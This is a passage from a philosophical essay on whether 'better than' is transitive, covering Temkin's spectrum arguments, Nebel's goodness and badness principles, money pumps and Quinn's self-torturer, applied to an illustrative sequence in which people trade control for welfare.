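If rankings depend on the list of options, as these solutions propose, Temkin's car buyer can no longer assume that a car rejected earlier is still worse than the one kept when a new car is added to the list. Temkin considers this a serious loss. He uses "nontransitive" both for cases in which transitivity fails and for cases in which it merely doesn't apply across different sets of alternatives. Handfield thinks Temkin overstates the loss. As long as the ranking is transitive within each list, every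 finite list contains at least one option that is no worse than any other, so a person can still choose sensibly.

Handfield raises a further risk for Temkin. If changing the list of options can upset transitivity, it might also reverse a comparison, so that A is better than B when they are the only options but worse than B when C is also available. In his reply to Horta, Temkin insists that A and B can't each be better than the other within any given context. That doesn't address Handfield's worry, which is about what happens between contexts.

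None of this removes the cycle that the ten-step rule produces. Applying the rule requires only the welfare and control of the two worlds being compared, so the result is the same whether or not a third world is available. W0, W10 and W20 therefore form a cycle even when all three are available together.

Handfield himself describes a relation with this structure, which he calls "more ertnog than". If two objects differ in height by at least two inches, the taller one is more ertnog. Otherwise, the heavier one is. In Muñoz's example, object A is 11 inches tall and weighs 5 pounds, B is 12 inches and 4 pounds, and C is 13 inches and 3 pounds. A is more ertnog than B, B is more ertnog than C, and C is more ertnog than A. This cycle arises without any outside alternatives.

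Handfield doesn't think goodness is like this. If he had to choose, he would rather accept that some outcomes can't be ranked against each other than that "better than" is nontransitive, partly because many philosophers already believe in unrankable outcomes. But the example shows that someone who wants to keep transitivity must do more than list the alternatives, and must also give a reason to reject rules like ertnog's for goodness.

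### The price of each premise

Temkin no longer claims that transitivity fails. He compares himself to a juggler with several precious, fragile balls who can't keep them all in the air. Whenever he lets one drop, he decides he can't bear to lose it, so he catches it and lets another go.

Rejecting transitivity would mean rebuilding much of the theory of rational choice. If we reject the First Standard View instead, we have to deny that a slightly sharper pain is generally better than a slightly milder one that lasts much longer. In the invented sequence, this would mean turning down a doubling of everyone's welfare at some step to keep 5 points of control.

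Rejecting the Second Standard View means accepting that large enough numbers can outweigh anything. Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of welfare, accept this. Temkin imagines an innocent person who suffers unbearable agony for many years and then dies a slow, lonely death, while each of a vast number of other people gets one lick of a lollipop. If every lick adds a little pleasure, total utilitarians must say that enough licks make this outcome better than one with neither the agony nor the lollipops. Temkin calls their position "admirably consistent" but thinks most people are right not to accept it.

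The utilitarian's conclusion is easier to accept in the delegation sequence, since nobody in W20 is in agony and everyone is far better off. A reader who is horrified by the conclusion about lollipops could still decide that W20 is better than W0. Temkin doesn't say which premise we should drop, and he expects people to keep disagreeing about it for years.

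## Do the meaning of "better" and the nature of goodness rule out a cycle?

The ten-step rule produces a cycle, but it may not be a rule about which world is *better*. If "better" can only stand for a transitive relation, it is a mistake to call W10 better than W0, W20 better than W10, and W0 better than W20, however sensible each comparison looks. Broome argues that "better" must be transitive because of how comparative words work. Nebel tries to rule out cycles without assuming transitivity, starting from the link between "better" and "good".

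### Broome's argument from comparatives

*Goodness is reducible to betterness* (Broome, 1993) holds that, as a fact of logic, the comparative "Fer than" is transitive for any property F, as with "taller than" and "wetter than". Broome's later chapter, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, treats "better than" as the comparative of "good", with the features that comparatives share. If he is right on both points, "better than" is transitive for the same reason as "taller than", and no example about pain or delegation could show otherwise.

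Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, give some evidence from ordinary speech. It sounds like a plain contradiction to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup is not better than the dessert. In another example, which they borrow, John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred. We can tell that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. We seem to infer this from the "-er" rather than from anything we know about the property.

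There are apparent exceptions. With some effort, we can use "more westerly" so that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York is more westerly than Istanbul, and Istanbul is more westerly than Tokyo. Dorr and colleagues reply that this use doesn't combine the normal meanings of "more" and "westerly", so it isn't a real comparative. They could dismiss Handfield's "more ertnog than" in the same way, because it has the form of a comparative but there is no property of being ertnog that comes in degrees.

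According to Nebel, Temkin answers this kind of argument by distinguishing two senses of "better than". He grants that one is transitive as a matter of logic or language, but he thinks the other, which concerns what we have most reason to prefer, need not be. He therefore regards views that violate transitivity as substantive positions about value, not misuses of English. Dorr and colleagues agree that these views are substantive, but they think a dispute about logic can be substantive too. They don't take up the spectrum examples, because they find the case for transitivity far more compelling than the alleged counterexamples.

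Temkin's answer seems right as far as it goes. Even if Broome has correctly described the English word "better", someone who follows the ten-step rule could stop using it and say that we have most reason to prefer W10 to W0, W20 to W10, and W0 to W20. The loop would remain, and we would still have the problem of what to choose.

The evidence from language still gives some reason to doubt Temkin's examples. His lecture audiences presumably took "better" in its ordinary sense, and if that sense is transitive, some of their answers must be false. One way to reconcile the answers is to treat "better" as context-sensitive. In *Parity, Intransitivity, and a Context-Sensitive Degree Analysis of Gradablity*, Benbaji develops an account of this type, on which Temkin's cases are consistent with the transitivity of comparatives.

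### Nebel's mixed spectra

The pain spectrum contains only bad experiences, and its mirror image contains only good ones. Nebel mixes the two. He begins with a life that has a year of agony and enough ecstasy to make it neutral overall, neither good nor bad. He supposes that three years of ecstasy are enough, but a reader who disagrees can add more ecstasy or shorten the agony. He calls the resulting sequence the bad spectrum with ecstasy:

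| Outcome | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year of agony | 3 years of ecstasy |
| B | 2 years, slightly less intense than in A | 3 years of ecstasy |
| C | 4 years, slightly less intense than in B | 3 years of ecstasy |
| D | 8 years, slightly less intense than in C | 3 years of ecstasy |
| … | … | … |
| Z | 2^25 years, mild | 3 years of ecstasy |

Each outcome seems worse than the one above it, but A seems worse than Z. This is the familiar cycle with some ecstasy added. Nebel then introduces the badness principle: if x is bad and y is worse than x, then y is bad.

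D is surely bad, since it has eight years of severe pain and only three of ecstasy. Anyone who doubts this can start the argument further down the sequence. E is worse than D, so E is also bad, and the same reasoning applies at each step down to Z. But A is worse than Z, so A must be bad as well, although Nebel designed it to be neutral.

This argument never uses transitivity. It doesn't infer that Z is worse than D, only that each outcome is bad if the one before it is. Given the badness principle, these four claims can't all be true:

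- Each outcome is worse than the one before it.
- A is worse than Z.
- Some of the outcomes are bad.
- Not all of the outcomes are bad.

More generally, if there is a betterness cycle, either everything in it is bad or nothing is.

Nebel thinks it would be hard to deny that some of the outcomes are bad. A month of moderate pain is bad if anything is, and at least one outcome in the table is worse than that. If all the outcomes are bad, adding enough pleasure to Z would make it good, because Z contains only mild discomfort. A would stay bad however much ecstasy we added if, as the Victorian writer Edmund Gurney held, no amount of pleasure can make up for sufficiently intense agony. In that case, the spectrum would again contain some outcomes that are bad and some that aren't.

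The mirror-image argument relies on the goodness principle: if x is good and y is better than x, then y is good. The year of agony stays the same, while the pleasure doubles in length and weakens slightly at each step. By D there are 24 years of intense pleasure, so D seems good, and every later outcome must be good too. Anyone who thinks the first outcome is better than the last must call the first good too, even though it is the same neutral life as before.

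Nebel considers a third version the most compelling. In the combined spectrum, both the pleasure and the pain change:

| Outcome | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2^25 years (about 100 million), mild | 1 year of agony |
| B | 3 × 2^24 years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly less intense |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 6 years, close to ecstasy | 2^24 years, mild |
| Z | 3 years of ecstasy | 2^25 years, slightly milder |

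Each step down the table halves the time spent in pleasure and doubles the time spent in pain, in return for slight changes in intensity, so each outcome seems much worse than the one before. Yet people who believe in cycles think that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as a few years of ecstasy, and no amount of mild pain is as bad as a year of agony. So they should call A bad, Z good, and Z better than A. But if A is bad, then so is B, and so is every later outcome, including Z.

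Apart from the comparisons and the two principles, this version requires only that something in the spectrum is good or bad and that the outcomes aren't all good or all bad. Nebel concludes that we should give up either the step judgments or the judgment about the ends of the spectrum. He isn't certain which, but he suspects it's the step judgments.

### Is anything better than a good thing also good?

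Nebel finds the goodness and badness principles obvious but admits that he has no decisive argument for them. He draws part of his support from the study of language, where most linguists and philosophers accept a rule called monotonicity for adjectives that come in degrees: if x is F and y is Fer than x, then y is F. The rule applies only if the standard stays the same. In an example from Dorr and colleagues, a $6 coffee can be expensive while a $7 sandwich isn't, because the coffee is expensive for a coffee and the sandwich isn't expensive for a sandwich.

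On one leading account of adjectives like "tall" and "good", people have degrees of height, and whoever is tall to one degree is also tall to every lower degree. You count as tall if you reach the degree that the context requires. Anyone taller than you has every degree of height that you have, so they count as tall too. A defender of cycles can object to applying this account to "good", because it places everything on a single scale, and Temkin doubts that goodness has one.

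Another account, which Nebel takes from the linguist Ewan Klein, is harder for Temkin to avoid. It defines the comparative in terms of the plain adjective, so that x is taller than y if x counts as tall in some comparison class and y doesn't. Now suppose that x is good and y is better than x, but y isn't good. Then x counts as good and y doesn't in the comparison class we are using now, so x is better than y. But we supposed that y is better than x, and Temkin agrees that they can't each be better than the other, even on the Essentially Comparative View.

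Both accounts help Nebel only if "better" is related to "good" as "taller" is to "tall". Rabenberg (2024), in *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*, notes in passing that people can reasonably dispute whether being better than something is the same as being more good than it. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, also doubts that "better" means "more good or less bad". If "better" doesn't mean this, Broome's argument from comparatives and this part of Nebel's both lose their basis. The goodness principle could still be true, but it would need other support.

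A different problem comes from Broome's own view that to call something good is to say it is better than some standard, which usually depends on the context. If I say it's a good thing you remembered the corkscrew, I mean it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. On this reading, the goodness principle becomes the claim that if x is better than the standard, and y is better than x, then y is better than the standard. This is just transitivity, so someone who doubts transitivity has no reason to grant it.

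The ten-step rule, with its invented figures, shows how the principle would fail. If W0 is the standard for goodness, W10 is good because it is better than W0. W20 is better than W10, but it isn't good because it is worse than W0. Nebel discusses fixed standards of this kind, such as a world with no sentient beings, and says that intuitively the principle still holds. Many people will share this intuition, but anyone who accepts the ten-step rule has already given up a very similar one.

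Another of Nebel's arguments uses Temkin's own sense of "better". If the goodness principle fails, it could be true that we ought to want x and ought to prefer y to x, but false that we ought to want y. Nebel thinks nobody could even want x and prefer y to x without wanting y. It would be like wanting it to rain and preferring dry weather to rain, but not wanting it to stay dry.

Perhaps that combination sounds impossible only because there are just two alternatives, rain and no rain. With three alternatives, wanting something may just mean preferring it to what would happen otherwise. Suppose W0 will happen if nobody acts. Someone who follows the ten-step rule wants W10, because they prefer it to W0. They prefer W20 to W10, but they don't want W20, because they prefer W0 to it. These preferences may be irrational, but they are possible, and Nebel himself says there is decent evidence that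 people often have nontransitive preferences.

Temkin attacked monotonicity directly in his 2012 book with an example about hair. He imagines a head that is evenly covered. Each step makes the distribution slightly less even but adds a great many hairs, so the head seems hairier. The final head has a bald spot six inches across, and Temkin thinks this head is bald, however many hairs surround the spot. He suggests that we use different criteria for "hairy" and "hairier than". A small change in the pattern might determine whether a head is hairy, but not which of two heads is hairier.

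We could treat delegation the same way. Perhaps a society is good only if its people have some minimum of control. A society below that minimum would not be good, but it could still be better than a good one if it had far more welfare.

Nebel's reply to the example about hair works here too. He doesn't see why a factor should matter so much to whether a head is hairy and so little to which head is hairier. If losing the last bit of necessary control turns a good society into one that isn't good, that loss ought to count heavily when we compare the two societies. We would then have reason to doubt that the step was an improvement.

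### Could nothing be good or bad?

Someone who accepts both principles can still keep the cycles by denying that anything is good or bad. Nebel calls this absurd, but he considers some ways to make it easier to accept.

In 1927 the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart discussed the idea that only qualities such as pleasure are good, in the sense that they make whatever has them better than it would otherwise be. On this view, we could try to improve lives without ever calling a life good. McTaggart rejected it because a life of nothing but undeserved suffering would make the world worse, and the best explanation seems to be that such a life is simply bad.

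We could also make "better" relative to a point of view, such as the status quo. Nebel illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Robert Adams about Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. Before she lost them, there may have been reason to hope for her sake that she would keep them. But a life with sight and hearing would have contained very little of what she came to care about, so as an adult she could reasonably have no wish for it. If our point of view also shifts as we move along a spectrum, each judgment may be true from its own point of view, and there need not be a cycle from any single point of view.

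Nebel replies that we can keep the point of view fixed. If we are deciding whether to bring someone into existence, and the combined spectrum lists the lives they might lead, then none of these lives is the status quo. Yet each still seems worse than the one before, while A seems worse than Z.

Rabenberg comes closest to defending the conclusion that Nebel finds absurd. He argues that no outcome is good, bad or neutral *for anyone*. He uses Ruth Chang's idea that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. If the details are right, 100 hours of unconsciousness is on a par for you with 100 hours of intense pleasure and intense pain. The two should still be on a par if we replace the last minute of unconsciousness with a minute of moderate pleasure, or with a minute of moderate pain.

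Rabenberg also argues that anything on a par with a good outcome is good. If the unconsciousness that ends in pleasure is good for you, then so are the mixed hours, and so is the unconsciousness that ends in pain. The unconsciousness that ends in pain clearly isn't good for you, so he concludes that the unconsciousness that ends in pleasure isn't either. He applies similar reasoning to "bad" and "neutral".

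Rabenberg thinks little would be lost, because outcomes could still be better or worse for people. Hedonists, for instance, could say what makes one life better than another without saying what makes a life good. If he is right, taking this way out means giving up less than Nebel supposes. But Rabenberg isn't defending cycles, and he doesn't claim that his argument extends from what is good for someone to what is good overall. He also expects some readers to reject parity rather than accept his conclusion.

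### Is W20 bad, or only worse than W0?

Nebel's principles also apply to the delegation sequence, whose figures are illustrative. Suppose W0 is a good world. If W1 is better than W0, then W1 is good by the goodness principle. If W2 is better than W1, then W2 is good too. If all 20 steps are improvements, then 20 uses of the principle lead to the conclusion that W20 is good. Someone who accepts the principle, agrees that W0 is good and thinks W20 is bad must reject at least one of the 20 judgments that a step is an improvement, even if they give up transitivity.

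They might answer that W0 is not good, since its welfare is only 1. But if any later world is good, every world after it is good too, including W20. To accept every step and still call W20 bad, they would have to say that all 21 worlds are bad, including W10, where people have half of their control and over a thousand times the welfare of W0.

This matters because those who warn about gradual disempowerment usually fear something much worse than a slightly less good future. A reader who accepts all 20 steps and thinks W20 would be a catastrophe can't avoid the problem by agreeing with Temkin that "better than" may not be transitive.

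The endpoint judgment, however, is only that W20 is *worse* than W0. Someone may think W20 is a good world because of its extraordinary comfort, but less good than one where people govern themselves. The goodness principle doesn't rule out such a cycle, because all 21 worlds can be good.

Nebel's method suggests a way to challenge this position too. Suppose we add the same incurable illness to every world, just serious enough to make W0 neutral. Welfare at W5 is 32 times as high as in W0, so W5 is presumably good despite the illness. By the goodness principle, W20 is good too. If W0 is still better than W20, W0 must also be good, which contradicts the assumption that the illness makes it neutral.

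This extension assumes that adding the illness to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result. That is plausible for most of the steps but less certain for the comparison between W0 and W20. People who are ill might care more about W20's comforts, so someone who preferred W0 could change their mind.

### Huemer's odd and even pains

Michael Huemer, whom Dorr and colleagues cite in defense of transitivity, has an argument that doesn't depend on what is good or bad. He uses a spectrum of 100 pains, from E1, a year of horrific torture, to E100, 2^99 years of barely noticeable discomfort. Each pain seems worse than the one before, but E1 seems worse than E100.

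We can now compare the collection of all the odd-numbered pains, from E1 to E99, with the collection of all the even-numbered pains, from E2 to E100.

1. Start with the odd collection. Replace E1 with E2, E3 with E4, and so on up to replacing E99 with E100. Each new pain is worse than the one it replaces.
2. So the even collection is worse than the odd collection.
3. Now start with the even collection. Replace E2 with E3, E4 with E5, and so on up to replacing E98 with E99. Each new pain is again worse than the one it replaces.
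4. Replace the remaining pain, E100, with E1. This is also worse, according to the judgment about the two ends.
5. So the odd collection is worse than the even collection.

The two collections can't each be worse than the other. Huemer thinks the most likely mistake is the judgment that E1 is worse than E100. Without that judgment, line 4 fails, and only the even collection is worse.

A defender of cycles would instead reject the assumption behind lines 2 and 5, which philosophers call a dominance principle. According to this principle, if we can pair up the members of two collections so that every member of the first is worse than its partner in the second, then the first collection is worse as a whole. We can't support this by replacing the pains one at a time, because that would give us a series of collections, each worse than the last, and we would need transitivity to conclude that the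 final collection is worse than the original. The principle therefore has to be plausible in its own right.

It is plausible, but Temkin argues that some dominance principles conflict with other widely held views. Suppose we can give one person 1,000 days of pain, or give 1,010 people one day each. Spreading the pain seems better. But now suppose we face this choice 1,000 times, with a different person at risk of the long pain each time. If we always spread the pain, all 1,010 people end up with 1,000 days of it. If we never do, only 1,000 people suffer that much, and the other ten have no pain at all. Always spreading the pain is therefore worse overall, even though it seemed better in each choice.

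Here the short pains add up within each person's life, so a defender of cycles could say that dominance fails only when the parts of a collection affect one another in this way. But the ten-step rule causes problems even when the parts don't affect one another.

Imagine three isolated societies, one in W0, one in W10 and one in W20, with the same invented figures as before. By the ten-step rule, the society in W0 would be better in W10, the society in W10 would be better in W20, and the society in W20 would be better in W0. Suppose all three move. Each is now in a better world, but there is still one society in W0, one in W10 and one in W20. Someone who accepts the rule must say either that things improved overall when the societies merely traded places, or that things didn't improve overall although every society did. If the societies move twice more in the same way, each will have improved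 three times and returned to the world it started in.

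## What happens to someone who acts on a cycle?

Temkin's car buyer, who compares two cars at a time and drops the worse one, relies on transitivity. If "better than" isn't transitive, the order of the comparisons can decide which car the buyer ends up buying.

### Choosing by elimination

Suppose someone uses the buyer's method on W0, W10 and W20 and compares them by the ten-step rule. Under this rule, the better of two worlds is the one with higher welfare if they are at most ten steps apart, and the one with more human control if they are farther apart. The rule and the figures behind it are illustrative.

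| First comparison | Winner | Next comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| W0 and W10 | W10 | W10 and W20 | W20 |
| W10 and W20 | W20 | W20 and W0 | W0 |
| W20 and W0 | W0 | W0 and W10 | W10 |

The world that enters the comparison last is always chosen, so whoever sets the order can produce any result. Temkin says of cycles in general that there is no more reason to reject B for being worse than A than to reject A for being worse than C.

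People who approve delegation one step at a time use this method in a fixed order. They compare W0 with W1 and drop W0, then compare W1 with W2 and drop W1, and so on. After 20 comparisons they are left with W20, which they have never compared with W0.

If they worked through the list from the other end, W20 would beat every world from W19 down to W10. It would then lose to W9, which is eleven steps away and has more control. W9 would beat every world from W8 down to W0, so they would choose W9 by following the same rule.

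### The dean's three contracts

A money pump is a series of trades in which someone pays for a thing she could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets his example in 1955, when a dean has three contracts on his desk:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because she would give up $500 for a higher rank. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. As with the ten-step rule, her preference depends on one consideration when the gap is small and on another when it is large.

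She starts with contract A. She slips the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and has lost $60, and the dean is ready to offer her the same trades again.

Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational. To draw a conclusion about which outcomes *are* better, we also need a link between betterness and choice. Handfield supplies one in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*: a rational person tries to judge which outcomes are better and then to bring them about. If betterness formed a cycle, this person might have to accept every trade in a money pump. On this argument, betterness must be transitive, because accepting every trade is plainly irrational.

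### Can the candidate keep her money?

The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that a person who foresees the trades can stop the pump. The candidate can work backwards from the last trade, a method called backward induction. If she ever holds B, she will pay to swap it for A, so trading C for B would leave her with A and less money. She prefers C to A, so she refuses B. She therefore makes only the first trade, from A to C, and has paid $20 for a contract she likes better than her first.

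Gustafsson accepts that foresight stops this pump. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, present another that it can't stop. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, explains it without using a single longer word. With the dean's contracts, it works like this. The candidate holds A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers:

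1. She can pay $20 to keep A, and the trading ends.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B, and the trading ends.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C.

At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. So at the second she is really choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the first she is really choosing between B and A minus $20, and she pays as long as $20 is too little to change her preference for A over B. She pays because she looks ahead, even though she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

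The scheme works on a cycle of any length, so a cycle through all 21 worlds would be no safer than one through three contracts. If adding the same small sum to every contract never changes the candidate's preferences, Gustafsson can also extend the scheme until the candidate pays more than $1,000,000.

An earlier pump of this type was weaker because backward induction can require a person to trust that she will choose well later, even after choosing irrationally, and it isn't obvious why she should. In the newer version, backward induction always recommends a move that ends the trading, so Gustafsson has to assume only that the person stays rational, and trusts herself to, as long as she has made no mistake.

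One objection is that she could refuse to pay for anything. Gustafsson replies that if she really prefers one contract to another, she must be willing to pay some sum, however small, to get it.

A subtler policy, which Gustafsson calls self-regulation, is to refuse only those trades that could lead to a result she would never pick from the full list. Nobody would pick "A minus $20" from a list that includes A, so under this policy she turns down the dean's first offer. Gustafsson's main reply is that she still has reason to pay, because if she refuses and then chooses rationally, she ends up with B, which she likes less than A minus $20.

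He also designs a pump meant to work against self-regulation. Suppose the candidate has a lottery ticket with an equal chance of winning A, B or C (the fees here are made up for illustration). She can pay $20 to keep the ticket and hear no more offers. If she declines, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer, for $40, to swap whatever she has won for the contract she prefers to it. She would accept in every case. But the swaps turn A into C, B into A and C into B, so she would still have an equal chance of each contract and be $40 poorer. She foresees this, so she pays the $20. Self-regulation gives her no reason to refuse, because she can expect to end up worse off than with the free ticket either way.

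She might instead say that ending up with A minus $20 is worse when A was available for free. Gustafsson answers that if we could redescribe outcomes as finely as we liked, we could excuse any series of choices. He would count two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference, and he denies that a rational person could care about this one. He may be dismissing it too quickly, since people do resent being cheated. But the resentment would have to be strong enough to make her prefer B to A minus $20, and the dean can always lower his price.

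Gustafsson thinks that whether someone's preferences are rational can't depend on whom she happens to meet. He isn't predicting that people with cyclic preferences will lose money, so pointing out that real deans don't behave like this is no defense of those preferences.

### Does a better option have to be chosen?

According to Handfield, Temkin replies that a cycle of betterness would not require anyone to make the trades. It would do so only if a rational person always had to take the best option available at the moment, a rule called local maximization. This is a poor rule, because someone who followed it would never accept a short-term sacrifice for a long-term gain, and so might never give up smoking or study for an exam.

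Handfield agrees, but thinks Temkin then needs to supply a better rule. Foresight isn't enough, since some pumps work even on people who have it. The obvious alternative is global maximization, under which people consider everything they could reach through a whole series of choices and aim for an option that nothing else beats. In a cycle, every option is worse than some other option, so the rule gives no guidance, and a person who followed it might as well pick the torture at the bad end of the pain spectrum. Handfield finds it absurd to call that choice rational.

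If betterness can't guide the choice, other moral considerations might. Temkin recalls a student, Carl Hoefer, who welcomed the spectrum arguments because they seemed to favor theories of duty or character over theories based on producing the best outcome. Temkin doubts that theories of duty or character escape the problem, and says that he and a correspondent, Morten Dahlback, worked out an argument that such theories face spectrum arguments of their own.

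Temkin's reply weakens the money pump as an argument about value. Losing money by acting on a set of judgments in one particular way doesn't show that the judgments are false. But if we accept cycles, we still need to know how to act on them, and Temkin doesn't offer a rule.

### When no step can be undone

The dean's scheme depends on getting the candidate back to contract A. If no step in the delegation sequence can be undone, nobody can complete a cycle. A chooser in W20 might gladly pay to return to W0, but she would be unable to.

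She loses in a different way. If she accepts every step that is better than staying where she is, she ends at W20 and stays there, although by her own rule W20 is worse than W0. Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* describes it as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, although each choice seems to serve them perfectly well.

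Foresight can help her here, at least if every refusal is final. Suppose that in each world she must either move to the next one or stop forever. She follows the ten-step rule and works backwards from the end:

| She is in | If she refuses, she stays in | If she accepts, she ends in | Steps apart | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W19 | W19 | W20 | 1 | accepts |
| W18 | W18 | W20 | 2 | accepts |
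| … | … | W20 | … | accepts |
| W10 | W10 | W20 | 10 | accepts |
| W9 | W9 | W20 | 11 | refuses |
| W8 | W8 | W9 | 1 | accepts |
| … | … | W9 | … | accepts |
| W0 | W0 | W9 | 9 | accepts |

From W10 onwards, W20 is close enough for its higher welfare to make it better, so she would go all the way. From W9, W20 is eleven steps away and its lower control makes it worse, so she stops at W9. In W0 to W8, she knows that she will stop at W9. It is close enough for its higher welfare to make it better than where she is, so she goes on to it. In the invented figures, W9 has welfare of 512 and 55 points of control.

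This is a far better result for her than W20, but not the one she would like most. By her own rule, W10 is better than both W9 and W0. She can't have it, because once in W10 she would carry on to W20. Her only reason for refusing a step she thinks is an improvement is that she knows what she would do next.

Where she stops also depends on how far delegation could go, even if she never goes that far. If it could go no further than W11, she would refuse the first step, because from any world between W1 and W10 she would go on to W11, which is eleven steps from W0. If it could go no further than W10, she would accept all ten steps. Suppose she believes W10 is the limit, moves there, and then learns that ten more steps are possible. She will accept those too. Looking ahead protects her only if she knows, before she leaves W9, how far the sequence goes.

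The result changes again if a refusal isn't final. Suppose she receives one offer a year for 20 years, and refusing means staying where she is until the next offer. Whatever world she is in, she accepts the final offer, because the next world is only one step away and has more welfare. The year before, refusing would leave her one step lower at the end than accepting, so she accepts then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so she ends at W20 even though she foresees the whole path.

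### Quinn's self-torturer

The best-known case of this kind comes from Quinn (1990), *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting, for which he gets $10,000, but he may never turn it down. At the start of each week he can try different settings before the dial goes back to where it was.

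He can't feel the difference between any two neighboring settings, so he always prefers the higher one, which pays him an extra $10,000. But at setting 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would return all $10,000,000 to have the device switched off. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle of 1,001 settings.

By the end, the current has to be strong enough to make the last comparison believable. *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) uses the same case as a model of people who keep putting off their goals. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, notes that the pain needn't be very intense at any moment. Because it never stops, even a moderate pain could ruin the rest of the man's life.

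His money corresponds to welfare in the delegation sequence, and his freedom from pain corresponds to human control. Neither he nor the chooser in W0 can go back. But he can't feel the loss from any single step, while the chooser knows that each delegation step reduces control by 5 points. He can also refuse one week and accept the next, so his position is closer to the version with yearly offers than to the one in which foresight stops at W9.

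It seems obvious that he should turn the dial up a few times and then stop. White asks what would explain this. If every advance makes sense, what mistake has he made when he reaches 1,000? And how can it be rational to stop earlier, when one more setting would bring him $10,000 and no increase in pain he could notice?

Quinn answers that the man should decide at the start where to stop and keep to that plan unless he learns something he hadn't foreseen. The plan gives him a reason to refuse the next step, which the dial and the money alone don't. White objects that this explains the mistake only if the man has made a plan. If he never makes one, assumes he will stop in time, and ends up in misery at 1,000, he has clearly gone wrong without abandoning any plan.

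Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman look for the mistake in the whole series of choices. In their view, the man wants a life reasonably free of pain, which is a vague goal, like writing a good book. No particular hour of typing is necessary for the book, but someone who never types won't write it. Similarly, no single turn of the dial ruins the man's life, but if he never stops, he fails to do what his goal requires. His conduct as a whole can then be irrational even though no single choice is.

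White thinks their account is also incomplete. He proposes that we judge the man's choices by the plans the man could reasonably have made at the start, even if he made none. This also fits the thought that if the man were offered only one choice, between two neighboring settings, he could reasonably take the higher one.

To apply White's proposal to the delegation sequence, we would need a way to tell which plans are reasonable. The ten-step rule helps a little. W1 to W10 are better than W0 and all the later worlds are worse than W0, so a plan to stop somewhere between W1 and W10 would leave the chooser better off than she began. But the rule can't justify any particular stopping point in that range, since W10 is better than W1 to W9, and W20 is better than W10.

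In *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, Duncan MacIntosh argues that it isn't irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose by them. If MacIntosh is right, the self-torturer may regret ending up at setting 1,000 without having chosen irrationally. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help the self-torturer avoid that outcome.

### Which world is best overall?

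All of these choosers could more easily decide where to stop if they knew which option was best overall. As Horta says of the pain spectrum, this question arises whether or not "better than" is transitive.

Several of the answers Horta considers also apply to delegation. Someone could rank the worlds only by welfare, which makes W20 the best, or only by control, which makes W0 the best. Either way, they give up one of the two conflicting values and can still accept transitivity.

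Someone could also choose a world in the middle, such as W9. But as in the middle of the pain spectrum, the reason for preferring W9 to W8 is equally a reason for preferring W10 to W9.

Another of Horta's candidates is the option that we prefer most strongly to the next one along. Someone who accepts cycles could join the two ends of the sequence into a loop and call W0 the best, because the preference for W0 over W20 may be stronger than the preference for any world over its neighbor. But Horta points out that "next" assumes the options have a fixed order of merit, which they lack without transitivity. We could just as well compare W1 or W2 with W20 and find a strong preference there too.

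Only those who deny transitivity can say that there is no fact about which option is best. Horta finds this reply odd because it amounts to saying that the problem has no solution or that we can't find one.

The ten-step rule shows that a cycle may leave little basis for choosing. Each of the 21 worlds is better than exactly ten others and worse than the other ten, so choosing the world that is better than the most others produces a 21-way tie. W5, for example, is better than W0 to W4, which have less welfare, and better than W16 to W20, which are too far away for their welfare to count, but it is worse than W6 to W15.

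Gustafsson discusses a more refined rule for people with cyclic preferences, which excludes an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. Every world in the sequence has exactly ten wins, so a world would need eleven wins to exclude another. The rule therefore excludes nothing, and W0, W9 and W20 are all permissible.

Horta is right that believers in transitivity also have to say which world is best, but their position is not quite as bad. If one of any two worlds is better than the other, and "better than" is transitive, then exactly one of the 21 worlds is better than all the rest. If every step is an improvement, that world is W20. Anyone who can't accept this answer has to find a step that makes things worse.

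## Is there a step that is not an improvement?

If "better than" is transitive and W20 is worse than W0, then at least one of the 20 steps between them is not an improvement, however good each step looks. The proof doesn't show which step that is or why it looked like an improvement.

### The proof

By transitivity, 20 improvements in a row would make W20 better than W0, which contradicts the endpoint judgment. So at least one step is not an improvement.

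This leaves open what is wrong with the step. The next world could be worse, or it could be exactly as good. The two worlds could also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Completeness rules out incomparability, because it says that of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. If we assume completeness as well, we can prove that some step makes things strictly worse:

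1. Find the last world in the sequence that is at least as good as W0, and call it L.
2. L isn't W20, because W20 is worse than W0. So another world, N, comes right after L.
3. N isn't at least as good as W0, so by completeness it is worse than W0.
4. L is at least as good as W0, and W0 is better than N. So L is better than N.

If L is better than W0, line 4 follows from transitivity. If L is exactly as good as W0, line 4 follows from the assumption that equally good things compare the same way with everything else.

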